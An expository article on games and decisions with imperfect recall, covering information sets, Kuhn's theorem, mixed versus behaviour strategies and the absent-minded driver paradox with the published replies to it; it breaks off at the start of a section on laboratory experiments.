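# Games and Decisions with Forced Forgetting: Imperfect Recall and Limits on Usable Information

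## Information sets, forgetting, and what a strategy may depend on

A player has imperfect recall if, at some point in a game, they can no longer use information they had earlier. For example, a driver may reach an exit without knowing whether it is the first or the second, a card player may have to bet again after forgetting their card, and two bridge partners, treated as one player, hold cards they may not show each other. Harold Kuhn distinguished such games from games with perfect recall in 1953, but theorists mostly left them alone for decades afterwards. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) returned to them in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, which deals with a single decision maker. They argued that some choices of interpretation matter only when recall is imperfect: where the player may randomise, what the player should believe on reaching a decision point,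 and when the player decides.

### A small game tree

Take a card game between Ann and Bob. Chance deals Ann a high or a low card, each with probability 1/2. Ann looks at the card and either folds, which costs her one dollar, or bets. If she bets, Bob, who has not seen the card, either calls or folds and pays her one dollar. If he calls, he pays Ann two dollars when the card is high, and she pays him two dollars when it is low.

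This game's tree begins at a root, where chance moves. Each point of the tree (a node) has one branch for every action available there, and a complete play is a single path from the root to an end point. Each end point has a payoff for each player. Ann wins exactly what Bob loses, so the game is zero-sum.

An information set is a group of decision points, or nodes, that the player cannot tell apart and at which the player must therefore use the same rule. Ann has two information sets of one node each, one for the high card and one for the low. Bob has a single information set with two nodes, "high card, Ann bet" and "low card, Ann bet". All nodes in an information set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could tell them apart by the available actions. A strategy assigns a choice to every information set, including those that play may never reach. Bob would like to call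 on low cards and fold on high ones, but he has no such strategy in this game because both nodes are in the same information set.

A Nash equilibrium gives each player a strategy such that no player gains by changing only their own. Here Ann always bets on a high card and bets on a low one with probability 1/3, and Bob calls with probability 2/3. When Bob plays this way, a bet on a low card earns Ann 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 2 = −1 on average, the same as folding, so she gains nothing by bluffing more or less often. When Ann plays this way, three in four of her bets come from a high card, so a call costs Bob 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1 on average, the same as folding. Ann wins an average of a third of a dollar per round.

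Bob's trouble is ignorance and has nothing to do with memory. He never knew the card.

### What counts as forgetting

Suppose now that Ann may double the stakes after a call, but has forgotten her card by then. This gives her a third information set, again with two nodes, and she had different information on the way to each. Game theorists describe this difference using a player's experience at a node, which is the sequence of the player's own information sets along the path and the action taken at each, ending with the information set that contains the node. Let H and L be the sets where Ann sees a high or a low card, and D the set where she may double. Her experience is (H, bet, D) at one node of D and (L, bet, D) at the other.

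A player has perfect recall if they have the same experience at any two nodes in the same information set, and imperfect recall otherwise. The original card game meets the condition for perfect recall because Bob's experience at both of his nodes consists only of his one information set, but the altered game violates it.

A player can forget in more than one way. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites a 1999 result by Ritzberger that splits perfect recall into three independent properties: a player remembers their own earlier actions, retains all earlier information, and can always tell what has already happened from what is still to come. Ann, who forgets her card, violates the second. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) calls her condition signal loss and distinguishes it from A-loss, in which a player remembers everything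 up to some point and then forgets only which action they took there. The third property fails when each of two information sets may come before the other, as for a worker who does two jobs in random order and, on starting either, cannot tell whether the other is already done.

The most drastic form of forgetting is absentmindedness, in which a single play can pass through the same information set more than once. If E is the driver's information set, his experience is (E) at the first exit and (E, continue, E) at the second, where he has forgotten that he made a choice at all. Kuhn's definition of a game excluded this possibility. According to Hillas and Kvasov's *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall*, the mathematician John Isbell allowed it in 1957, calling games without repeated visits linear and the wider class nonlinear. The names come from the shape of the payoff function,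 which determines whether a player alone can gain by randomizing.

### One draw or many

A pure strategy fixes one action at each information set. A player can add chance in two ways. A mixed strategy randomly selects a complete deterministic plan once, before play. A behaviour strategy assigns a separate lottery over actions to each information set, drawn independently at each visit. For example, Ann could roll a die before the deal to decide whether to bet on every card (probability 1/3) or only on high cards (2/3). Or she could look at her card first, bet if it is high, and roll the die only if it is low, betting with probability 1/3. Bob cannot detect the difference, and it does not affect him.

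Kuhn's theorem of 1953 makes this general. If a player has perfect recall, then every mixed strategy of that player has an equivalent behaviour strategy, one that gives every end point the same probability whatever the other players do. For a node h, let π(h) be the total probability that the mixed strategy gives to pure strategies that make all of the player's own moves on the path to h. Let π(h, a) be the part of this total from pure strategies that then choose action a. At the information set containing h, the behaviour strategy plays a with probability π(h, a)/π(h). (If π(h) is zero, the player's own moves never lead to h, and any lottery will do.) Under perfect recall, the player has made the same moves at the same information sets on the way to every node in the set, so the ratio is the same at all of them and defines a single lottery. When these ratios are multiplied along a path,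 everything cancels except the last numerator, which is the probability that the mixed strategy gave to the player's moves on that path. Without perfect recall, the ratio can differ between two nodes of one information set, and then it does not define a single lottery for that set.

The opposite translation, from behaviour strategies to mixed ones, works under a weaker condition, that no play visits an information set twice. Hillas and Kvasov find this result almost implicit in Kuhn and credit Isbell with the formal proof. Kuhn also proved that if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, the game must have perfect recall, so perfect recall is both necessary and sufficient for the equivalence. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) points out that most textbooks leave out this converse. Behaviour strategies are far easier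 to work with, and Foo and Schipper give this as one reason why nearly all the literature, pure and applied, assumes perfect recall.

The equivalence can fail in a game with only two moves. Ann chooses left or right, forgets which she chose, and chooses left or right again. She wants the two moves to match. Let p and q be the probabilities that she chooses left at the first and second moves, respectively.

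| Strategy | Left, left | Left, right | Right, left | Right, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: one fair coin picks "left twice" or "right twice" | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Behaviour: separate lotteries p and q | pq | p(1 − q) | (1 − p)q | (1 − p)(1 − q) |

With separate lotteries, Ann avoids every mismatch only if both middle entries are zero, which requires p and q to be both 1 or both 0. She then always ends up on the same side, so no behaviour strategy lets her match for certain and also be unpredictable. If she tosses a fair coin at each move, she matches half the time.

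On her own Ann has no need to be unpredictable, and "left twice" serves her perfectly. An opponent changes that. Hillas and Kvasov study a slight variant of a game of Kuhn's in which a fair coin picks one of two players. The player picked either goes out, paying the other 1, or stays in. If that player stays in, player 1 chooses between S and D without knowing whom the coin picked. S transfers 2 to the player picked, and D transfers 2 away from that player. When the coin picks player 1 and he stays in, he has therefore forgotten, by his second move, that he made the first. His expected payoffs are:

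| Player 1's plan | Player 2 stays in if picked | Player 2 goes out if picked |
|---|---|---|
| In, then S | 0 | 3/2 |
| In, then D | 0 | −1/2 |
| Out, and S if asked | −3/2 | 0 |
| Out, and D if asked | 1/2 | 0 |

With a mixed strategy, player 1 can correlate his two moves. If he plays "in, S" with probability 1/4 and "out, D" with probability 3/4, he secures 3/8 whatever player 2 does. With a behaviour strategy, he stays in with probability x and independently plays S with probability s. His payoff is then (1 − x)(1/2 − 2s) if player 2 stays in and x(2s − 1/2) if player 2 goes out. The factors 1/2 − 2s and 2s − 1/2 are negatives of each other, so at least one of the two payoffs is zero or less, and zero is the most he can guarantee. Correlating his moves therefore raises the payoff he can guarantee from 0 to 3/8. The game has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

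To carry out the mixed strategy, player 1 has to remember at his second move a draw made before the game. If he remembers that the draw came out as "in, S", he also knows what he does when the coin picks him. Allowing mixed strategies in a model of a forgetful player therefore restores some of the information that the information sets remove. For this reason, Tewolde, Zhang, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, use behaviour strategies instead. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) does the same for the same reason.

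A player who knows her own plan can sometimes work out what she is supposed to have forgotten. Suppose Ann's plan is "left twice" and she knows it. At the second move she can infer that she went left at the first, even if her information set leaves this open. This is harmless as long as the plan stays fixed, because the inference tells her nothing that she could not have foreseen before play. It becomes a problem if she can switch plans during play and still know which plan she is on. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, report Halpern's 1997 observation that the information sets then describe the player's knowledge badly, because she may be using different strategies at two nodes of the same set and could tell the nodes apart by noticing which strategy she is using. Much of the argument about what forgetful players should do mid-game depends on whether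 to assume that they can switch plans and keep track of the switch.

### When a lone player gains from a coin

Ann gained nothing by randomising in her matching problem when she had no opponent. Isbell showed more generally that if a single decision maker is not absentminded, then for every behaviour strategy some pure strategy does at least as well. Piccione and Rubinstein give the proof.

Pick any information set and hold the player's behaviour everywhere else fixed. Since no play visits the set twice, the probability of each end point contains at most one factor from the lottery used there. The expected payoff therefore has the form

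b(a₁)g₁ + b(a₂)g₂ + … + g,

where b(a₁), b(a₂) and so on are the probabilities of the actions at this set, and the numbers g₁, g₂, … and g do not depend on them. This expression is linear in the probabilities: apart from the constant g, it is a weighted average of g₁, g₂ and the rest, and no average exceeds its largest term. So the player can put all the weight on the best action without loss. Repeat this at every information set, and a pure strategy remains.

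A lone player, absentminded or not, cannot do better with a mixed strategy than with the best pure strategy. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies it randomizes over, so the best of those does at least as well.

The first argument fails under absentmindedness, because a play that visits the set twice multiplies two probabilities from the same lottery. Gimbert and colleagues give about the smallest example possible. A player faces two successive nodes in one information set, with actions a and b at each, and receives 1 for playing a and then b, and 0 otherwise. The pure strategies "always a" and "always b" both earn 0, and so does any mixed strategy, since each draw yields one of those two. A player who chooses a with probability x at each visit earns x(1 − x), a quadratic that peaks at 1/4 when x is one half, strictly between the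 two pure strategies.

The same construction works in any tree with absentmindedness, where some path visits an information set twice. The payoff is 1 at one end point that the player can reach only by taking different actions at the two visits, and 0 everywhere else. No pure strategy reaches that end point, but a behaviour strategy that gives every action positive probability sometimes does. Piccione and Rubinstein claim only that suitable payoffs exist for every such tree. With other payoffs, an absentminded player may still do best with a pure strategy.

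A player who forgets an earlier action may need a mixed strategy to get an outcome that behaviour strategies cannot produce, while an absentminded player may need a behaviour strategy to get one that mixed strategies cannot produce. For games with several players and repeated visits to the same information set, Hillas and Kvasov look for equilibria in "general strategies", where a player draws one behaviour strategy at random before play and then follows it.

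### What an information set can stand for

Under the definition, a player must treat several nodes alike, but the definition doesn't include a reason. Piccione and Rubinstein offer three. The obvious one is loss of memory, where somebody takes several actions in a row and no longer knows what came before. The second is a failure of inference. A driver may have a perfect picture of every intersection in his mind and still be unable to work out that this one is the seventeenth. This reading brings the subject closer to bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited powers of reasoning. In the third, which goes back to Isbell, the decision maker is an organisation whose many agents want the same thing and act at different moments. The organisation has to keep its instructions simple, or the agents cannot communicate, and a strategy is the collection of instructions they receive.

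Bridge fits the third reading. Gimbert and colleagues treat a partnership as one player who forgets the first partner's cards when the second has to bid. Tewolde and colleagues add cases from computing, such as a driving assistant that must judge a human driver's skill but is not allowed to store data about that person.

The tree and the theorems are the same under every reading, but the readings differ in which strategies make sense. A mixed strategy makes sense for an organisation, which can toss a coin at headquarters and write the result into everybody's instructions. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that research on teams which agree on a plan beforehand does use mixed strategies. A forgetful individual has no headquarters to pass the result on to later decisions. The readings also differ in what a change of mind affects. An agent who departs from an organisation's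 instructions changes only one move, but a single person who reconsiders at one exit might well expect to reason the same way at the next. Piccione and Rubinstein find some appeal in both assumptions and regard neither as universally valid.

Some theorists think that the information set should not have to carry so many meanings. Kuhn described perfect recall as the condition that each player is "allowed by the rules of the game to remember" earlier knowledge and choices. Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, object that it is unclear how rules could stop anybody from remembering, since memory belongs to the person, not the game. They propose specifying the messages that players receive under the rules separately from what each player retains of them. In their version of the driver example, the driver receives the same message at each exit, "You are at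 a crossing". A driver with a perfect memory would remember one message at the first exit, and two messages with his decision to drive on between them at the second, so he could tell the exits apart, while a driver who remembers only the latest message could not.

Battigalli and Generoso prove that every system of information sets arises from some such pair of messages and memory, and show that different pairs can produce the same system. In one of their examples, Dave knows which action the previous player took but not whether Ann or Bob took it. The rules may have concealed the name, or Dave may have heard it and forgotten it. Which of these happened doesn't affect what a given strategy earns, but a notepad would help Dave only if he forgot the name.

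The usual model does not let the player take notes. Piccione and Rubinstein grant that people can affect what they remember, but assume that the decision maker may not use any external device to keep track of information he would otherwise forget. A driver who could tie a knot in his handkerchief at the first exit would have two information sets instead of one, so he would be playing a different game. A limit of this kind is an exogenous constraint, meaning that the description of the game fixes it and the player can neither remove it nor give up some payoff to loosen it.

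In models with a cost of memory, the player weighs the benefit of remembering against that cost, so the amount of forgetting is a result of the analysis rather than an assumption. Piccione and Rubinstein point to the literature on machines that play repeated games, in which players bear a cost for being able to tell one past from another. *Conditional Recall* moves further from the fixed limit by making forgetting an action. Before a move, the player may change which information sets he or she will pass through later, and a player who expects to regret the loss can decline to do so. Under an exogenous constraint, a player may foresee the loss just as clearly but can only choose a plan that takes it into account.

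## The absent-minded driver: planning the trip and deciding at the exit

Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate many of their points with a problem that has one player and one information set. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. He knows while planning that when he reaches an exit, he will not be able to tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

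### A driver without a coin

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise. If he plans to leave at every exit, he leaves at the first one and gets 0. If he plans to continue at every exit, he gets 1. To get home he must continue at the first exit and leave at the second, and neither plan does that. So he decides to continue.

Then he comes to an exit. With this plan he passes both exits on every trip, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. Continuing will take him to the motel, worth 1. Leaving has an expected value of 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, so he now wants to leave. Yet all that has happened since he left the bar is that he has reached an exit, as he knew he would. People usually abandon a plan because their tastes have changed or because they have learned something about the world, and neither is true of him.

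If the driver thinks further, the case for leaving fails. The same reasoning would have led him to leave at the first exit, so if he trusts it, he must be at the first exit now, where he should continue. But if he would always continue, he is equally likely to be at either exit, and leaving looks better again.

Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because two principles conflict, and both are hard to give up. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not check it again unless they get new information or their preferences change. The second is that a person should always do what has the highest expected payoff given their current beliefs. The driver relies on the first principle when he plans in the bar, but he leaves the highway because he follows the second at the exit.

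### A driver with a coin

Now let the driver randomise. He continues with probability p at each exit, with a fresh draw each time, so this is a behaviour strategy. He ends up in the disastrous area with probability 1 − p, at home with probability p(1 − p) and at the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

V(p) = p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

This peaks at 4/3 when p = 2/3. A fair coin would give him 5/4, and always continuing would give him 1. Continuing with probability 2/3 is therefore ex ante optimal, meaning best as judged before play begins.

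To model what the driver believes when he reaches an exit, Piccione and Rubinstein mainly use frequency beliefs, which weight each decision point by how often the player visits it in the long run. If the driver made the trip many times with p = 2/3, he would reach the second exit twice for every three times he reached the first. So he assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first exit.

Suppose he now considers continuing with some other probability q from here on, both at this exit and at the next one if there is a next one. If he is at the first exit, this is worth 4q − 3q². If he is at the second, it is worth q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q. On average it is worth

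3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q) = 8/5 + 6q/5 − 9q²/5.

Keeping to q = 2/3 is worth 8/5, but switching to q = 1/3 is worth 9/5, the maximum, so he wants to leave with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. The coin has not removed the conflict. If he made this switch whenever he reached an exit, he would make it at the first exit on every trip, and his average payoff would be V(1/3) = 1, no better than if he always went on to the motel.

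Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time consistent if, at every information set that the player reaches, no other strategy for the rest of play looks better given the beliefs held there. The plan p = 2/3 fails this test. To find a rule that passes, let p be the rule that the driver has been following, so that he is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + p). Continuing with probability q from now on is then worth

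[(4q − 3q²) + p(4 − 3q)] / (1 + p).

The derivative of this with respect to q is zero when 4 − 6q − 3p = 0, so his best choice is q = 2/3 − p/2. He keeps his rule only if q = p, which gives p = 4/9, so the only time-consistent rule is to leave with probability 5/9. When he plans at the bar, the expected payoff from this rule is 4 × 4/9 − 3 × 16/81 = 32/27, or about 1.19. That is less than he gets from the best plan (4/3) or from tossing a fair coin.

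The loss arises because the test of time consistency includes one effect of continuing twice. Suppose the driver slightly increases his chance of continuing. At the first exit, the gain per unit is 4 − 3p, because he goes on to the second exit instead of getting 0. At the second exit, the loss per unit is 3, because he gives up home for the motel, but he gets there only with probability p, so the expected loss is 3p. In the bar he counts each effect once and sets 4 − 3p − 3p equal to zero, which gives p = 2/3. The test of time consistency includes the 3p loss once for the case where he is at the first exit and looking ahead, and again for the case where he is already at the second. This gives 4 − 3p − 3p − 3p = 0, and p = 4/9.

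The conflict can arise even when the player is free to randomize but his best plan doesn't require it. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a player comes to two points that he cannot tell apart, chooses L or R at each, and then chooses L or R once more at a further information set. He gets 1 for choosing L all three times, 3 for L followed by R and R, and 0 otherwise. His best plan is to choose L throughout, which gives him 1 for certain. But when he reaches one of the first two points, he assigns each probability 1/2, and switching to R for the rest of play then seems to be worth 3/2.

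### One visit at a time

A standard way for economists to model a person who may not follow their own plans is to treat the person as several selves, one for each information set. Piccione and Rubinstein trace this approach to Strotz's work of 1956. All the selves have the same payoffs, but each controls only its own information set and takes the behaviour of the others as given. Under perfect recall, the division into selves makes little difference, because the best plans are the same as the ones these selves can sustain. The driver has only one information set, so one self controls both exits, which again gives the rule of leaving with probability 5/9.

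Piccione and Rubinstein therefore modify the approach by treating the driver at each visit as a separate self. A driver who considers a change at one exit assumes that he will follow the old rule at any other exit he reaches, whatever he does now. A strategy is modified multiself consistent if, at every information set the player reaches, no action is better than any action the strategy uses, given frequency beliefs and with behaviour at all other visits held fixed.

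The driver's best plan passes this test. At p = 2/3 he believes that he is at the first exit with probability 3/5, and

- leaving is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5;
- continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to change the odds. No other rule passes. If he continues with probability p at every other visit, continuing at this one is worth (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) more than leaving. This is positive when p is below 2/3, so he would do better to continue, and negative when p is above 2/3, so he would do better to leave. A driver without a coin therefore has no rule that passes, because he wants to leave if his rule is to always continue, and wants to continue if his rule is to always leave.

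Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every ex ante optimal strategy is modified multiself consistent. The proof uses the fact that the expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities of the actions. Take an information set and treat the probability of each action there as a separate variable. If a path through the tree takes action a at this set twice, the probability of that path contains the variable for a twice, and differentiating gives two terms, one for each visit. In each term the player takes a for certain at one visit and follows the old strategy everywhere else. Adding up these terms over all paths and grouping them by decision point h gives

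∂V/∂(probability of a) = Σ P(h) × (expected payoff from taking a at h alone),

where P(h) is the probability of reaching h. Frequency beliefs are proportional to P(h). The derivative is therefore the expected payoff from taking a at the present visit, multiplied by the expected number of visits. If some action did better at a single visit than an action in use, moving a little probability to it would raise the payoff from the whole plan, and the plan could not have been optimal.

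Let x be the probability of continuing and y the probability of leaving, so V = x² + 4xy. The derivatives are 2x + 4y and 4x, and both equal 8/3 at x = 2/3 and y = 1/3. The driver visits 5/3 exits per trip on average, and dividing 8/3 by 5/3 gives the 8/5 found above. This equality between continuing and leaving depends on how the driver forms beliefs about which exit he is at. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the exits on it. Under that rule, he believes he is at the first exit with probability 2/3, so continuing is worth 5/3 and leaving is worth 4/3.

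However, a strategy can pass the test without being optimal. With the payoffs changed to 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 at the motel, V(p) = 1 − p + 2p², and the best plan is always to continue, for a payoff of 2. But a driver whose plan is always to leave knows that any exit he reaches is the first. If he continued just this once, he would leave at the next exit and get 0, so he leaves and gets 1.

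With these payoffs, even the worst possible rule, continuing with probability 1/4, passes the test. It gives the driver 7/8, the lowest value of V. Yet at an exit, leaving and continuing are worth 4/5 each, so he has no reason to change. The test only checks whether a small shift in probability would help, and it wouldn't at either the bottom or the top of a smooth curve. Time consistency works better in this version of the problem because the driver can consider changing his behaviour at both exits together, and only the plan of always continuing passes.

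An inferior strategy can also persist without absentmindedness. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a player who forgets an earlier move can get stuck on the worse of two matching pairs of actions. Ann's matching problem has this form if she earns 2 for going right twice, 1 for going left twice and nothing for a mismatch. If she expects to go left at one move, she should also go left at the other.

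### Two questions that divide the replies

The journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published the driver problem in 1997 together with several replies. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) called the example provocative and worth having but denied that it contains a paradox. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) attributed the paradox to the way the problem is written down. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answered them in the same issue and sorted the replies by their positions on whether there is a planning stage before play and whether the driver at an exit can control what he does at later ones.

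| Approach | Is there a planning stage? | What does a choice at an exit control? | Chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time consistency | Yes | This exit and any later one | 5/9 |
| Aumann and colleagues | Yes | This exit only | 1/3 |
| Gilboa | No | This exit only | 1/3 |

Aumann and colleagues hold that a driver at one exit "can determine the action only there, and not at the other intersection". He also knows that he will reason the same way at both exits. His choice must therefore be the best one given what he does at the other exit, and it must be the same as what he does there. They call a choice that meets both conditions action-optimal, and a choice that is best when he plans in the bar planning-optimal. Action-optimality rests on the same idea as Piccione and Rubinstein's modified multiself consistency, and they thank Aumann and Roger Myerson for discussions that helped to shape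 it. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry repeat that a planning-optimal decision is also action-optimal.

A driver may have several action-optimal rules, as the changed payoffs above show, and only one of them may be worth following. Aumann and colleagues reply that an absent-minded driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage. He picks the best rule while still in the bar, and on the road he finds no reason to depart from it.

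Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, a draft paper in philosophy, finds this unsatisfying. Suppose that the driver expects to continue with probability r at this exit and p at any other. His expected payoff at the exit is

[4(r + p) − 6rp] / (1 + p).

When p = 2/3, this is 8/5 for every r. The driver should therefore stick to 2/3 only if he is sure that he uses 2/3, but if he is sure of that, he has no reason to prefer 2/3 to any other probability. Schwarz asks how he can then be sure. One answer is that he settled on 2/3 in the bar and nothing has given him a reason to change. But then he cannot work out what to do from the calculation at the exit alone.

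Schwarz also objects that the two conditions do not rank the remaining options, which matters if the driver has only a few coins to choose from or has to pay for them. Schwarz mistakenly adds in the draft that no rule meets both conditions if the first exit also leads to a motel worth 1. In that case V(p) = 1 + 3p − 3p², which peaks at p = 1/2. The driver then assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first exit. Leaving and continuing are worth 2 each, so p = 1/2 meets both conditions.

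Piccione and Rubinstein accept that the assumptions of Aumann and colleagues are possible and even plausible, but not that they are the only way to understand the problem. Aumann and colleagues had dismissed the idea that a driver could control his action at another exit as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask in reply what mysterious process leads a driver to treat a change of mind now as a single event, with no bearing on what he will do in identical circumstances a few minutes later.

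They also object to the remark that the case without randomisation is not particularly interesting. In their view, rationality is about choosing from a given set of options, which need not include tossing a coin. Without that option, no action-optimal choice exists and the conflict between bar and exit remains in full.

### Two agents in place of one driver

Gilboa argues that a properly formulated decision problem never puts two decision points on the same path into one information set. He models the driver as two agents with the same payoffs. Chance assigns one agent to each exit, and neither knows which exit is theirs. Each agent acts at most once per trip, so neither forgets anything.

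If the agents continue with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected payoff of both is

½ p₁(4 − 3p₂) + ½ p₂(4 − 3p₁) = ½ [4(p₁ + p₂) − 6p₁p₂].

The game has one equilibrium in which they behave alike. Both continue with probability 2/3, as in the driver's best plan, and earn 4/3.

The expression in brackets is the same as in Aumann and colleagues' calculation, with one agent's probability in place of r and the other's in place of p. Only the divisor differs, and it does not affect which choice is best. Lipman (1997) observed in *More Absentmindedness* that the two replies make essentially the same argument.

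Lipman also thinks that Gilboa's version resolves Grove and Halpern's related puzzle about why the trip seems to be worth 4/3 in the bar and 8/5 at an exit. One of Gilboa's two agents never has to act if the other goes first and exits, in which case both get 0. An agent who reaches an exit can rule this out. At p = 2/3, each agent has a 5/6 chance of having to act, so his expected payoff given that he acts is 4/3 divided by 5/6, or 8/5. Reaching an exit therefore gives an agent new information, whereas the driver in the original story always knew that he would reach one.

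Piccione and Rubinstein object first that the two-agent game removes by definition what made the driver's problem difficult, the possibility that he controls his own later action. They doubt that anybody would see the drive home as a meeting of two selves, each equally likely to go first and each taking the other's behaviour as fixed. Their second objection concerns another kind of equilibrium, in which one agent always continues and the other always leaves. If the agent who continues goes first, they get home and earn 4, and if the other goes first, they earn 0. The average is 2, and neither agent can gain by changing strategy. In the original problem, no behaviour strategy is worth more than 4/3, and no mixed strategy more than 1. The agents can do better because they can use different strategies, while the driver must use the same one at both exits.

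To rule out this equilibrium, Gilboa's version must also require the agents to behave alike. That requirement is natural when the agents represent two visits by the same forgetful driver. However, it restores part of what the division into agents removed, because it assumes that the same person, reasoning the same way, is at both exits.

Lipman doubts that there is one correct way to model what an agent with imperfect recall perceives. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Lipman describes another approach, in which the driver assumes that the strategy he picks at one exit will also apply at any later exit, and the only stable rule is again to leave with probability 5/9. They fully agree with Lipman that the model does not determine which assumption to use.

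Battigalli and Halpern also arrive at leaving with probability 1/3. Battigalli lets a player who reconsiders change the present action, and later actions only at information sets that the original plan would never have reached, on the grounds that one cannot send new orders to somebody still following the old plan. Piccione and Rubinstein reply with the example of an officer in the field who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still tell it to open fire. Halpern assumes that the driver reconsiders only at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver who takes his wish to change the plan as a sign that he is at the first exit should not also infer something from his wish to keep it.

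### A program that asks for confirmation

Aumann and colleagues had complained that Piccione and Rubinstein had not yet given an explicit scenario that displays a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that this is like asking to meet the barber in the old logical puzzle, who shaves exactly those people who never shave themselves. No such barber can exist, because he would have to shave himself if and only if he did not. Deriving the driver's reasoning from assumptions that guarantee consistent behaviour would produce no paradox.

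They do offer another version of the story, in which the driver runs a program at every exit to compute the rational strategy. He can then type Y to carry out the program's answer, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some fixed probability p* at this exit and any later one. It seems that a rational driver should type Y whatever p* is, since the program has just computed the rational thing to do.

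If the program's answer is to continue with probability 2/3, and the driver believes he typed Y at any earlier exit, then by the calculation above N looks better for every p* between 0 and 2/3. When p* is 1/3, for example, N seems to be worth 9/5 and Y only 8/5. The only answer he would always confirm is the time-consistent one, to continue with probability 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein add that it is easy to design a different test that this answer fails.

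This version answers one objection to time consistency, because the new program stays in place and the driver's choice controls what happens at the next exit. But typing N is still not a good policy. A driver who accepts p* = 1/3 whenever the program offers it accepts it at the first exit of every trip, and earns 1 on average. His calculation is wrong because it assumes that if he is now at the second exit, he typed Y at the first. His reasons for typing N now would have applied there too.

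### Keeping to the plan

The driver could also ignore where he is. At each exit he would remember the plan he made in the bar, or work it out again, and follow it. He would then be following updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts on the policy that was best before the agent observed anything. The formula for the expected payoff, 4p − 3p², has no term for the driver's location, so he needs no beliefs about it and can do the same calculation at either exit.

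This policy has some clear advantages over action-optimality. It is simpler, and a driver without a coin can follow it by continuing, whereas no choice is action-optimal for him. When several rules are action-optimal, as with the changed payoffs, a driver who follows this policy uses the best one without needing a separate planning stage to choose it. And because he makes the same calculation at both exits, he won't plan one thing and do another.

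The driver at an exit does seem to have a reasonable opinion about where he is, and it is strange that this opinion should have no bearing on what he does there. If somebody offered him a bet on whether it was the first exit, he would need a probability. The policy also does not explain what is wrong with the calculation that favors switching. Double counting the second exit explains the error in that calculation, but variants of the calculation give other answers. For instance, if the driver lets his belief change along with the rule he is considering, the best probability of continuing is about 0.53.

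Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They leave unsettled how a driver who forms beliefs and maximises his expected payoff at the exit could arrive at it. Besides splitting the driver into selves, they mention giving up expected payoff maximisation in cases like this one. In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, a state of the world does not depend on what the agent does. "I am at the second exit" is not such a state, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first.

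In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Rabinowicz (2003) argues that the driver has no real reason to abandon his plan once he is on the road. The driver does evaluate his strategies differently at that point, since he may already have passed the first exit, in which case he can no longer carry out the whole of any strategy. But he expected this change all along. Aumann and colleagues take a similar position, though they argue for it somewhat differently.

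### A driver who recognises only the first exit

In all these versions, the driver cannot tell the two exits apart. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a different kind of forgetfulness at the end of their original paper. At the first exit the driver knows where he is, but at the second he cannot tell whether he is at the first or the second. The set of exits he considers possible is therefore {first} at the first exit and {first, second} at the second. These sets overlap, so unlike ordinary information sets, they do not partition the decision points into separate groups.

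Board (2003), in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, studied several variants of this kind and found that a planning-optimal strategy may not be action-optimal. The original payoffs show how this can happen. The best plan is to continue when sure of being at the first exit and to leave when unsure, which always brings the driver home for a payoff of 4. Suppose he is now at the second exit but unsure which exit it is, and gives each probability 1/2 because he reaches both on every trip. Leaving is then worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2. If he continues just this once, he expects to leave at the next exit and get home if this is the first exit, or to end up at the motel if it is the second, which is worth 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/2. He therefore continues and misses his exit.

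Leaving with probability 2/3 is the only rule for the unsure driver that passes the single-visit test. It gives him an average payoff of 3 instead of 4.

The proof that optimal plans pass the test breaks down here because his beliefs no longer match the places where he uses the rule. He uses the rule for being unsure only at the second exit, so it affects the value of his plan only there. Yet when he reaches that exit, he gives half the weight to being at the first, where he would never be unsure. If he noticed that he would have recognised the first exit, he could work out that he is at the second. The variant therefore describes a driver who both forgets the road behind him and fails to draw this inference. Board also shows that, when information sets can overlap, an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

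## The absent-minded driver in the laboratory

Theorists disagree about what the driver should do when he reaches an exit. A few experimenters have put people in something like his position to see what they do. The hard part is making people forget a choice they made a minute ago, and each way of doing this limits what the results can show.

### Two people in place of one driver

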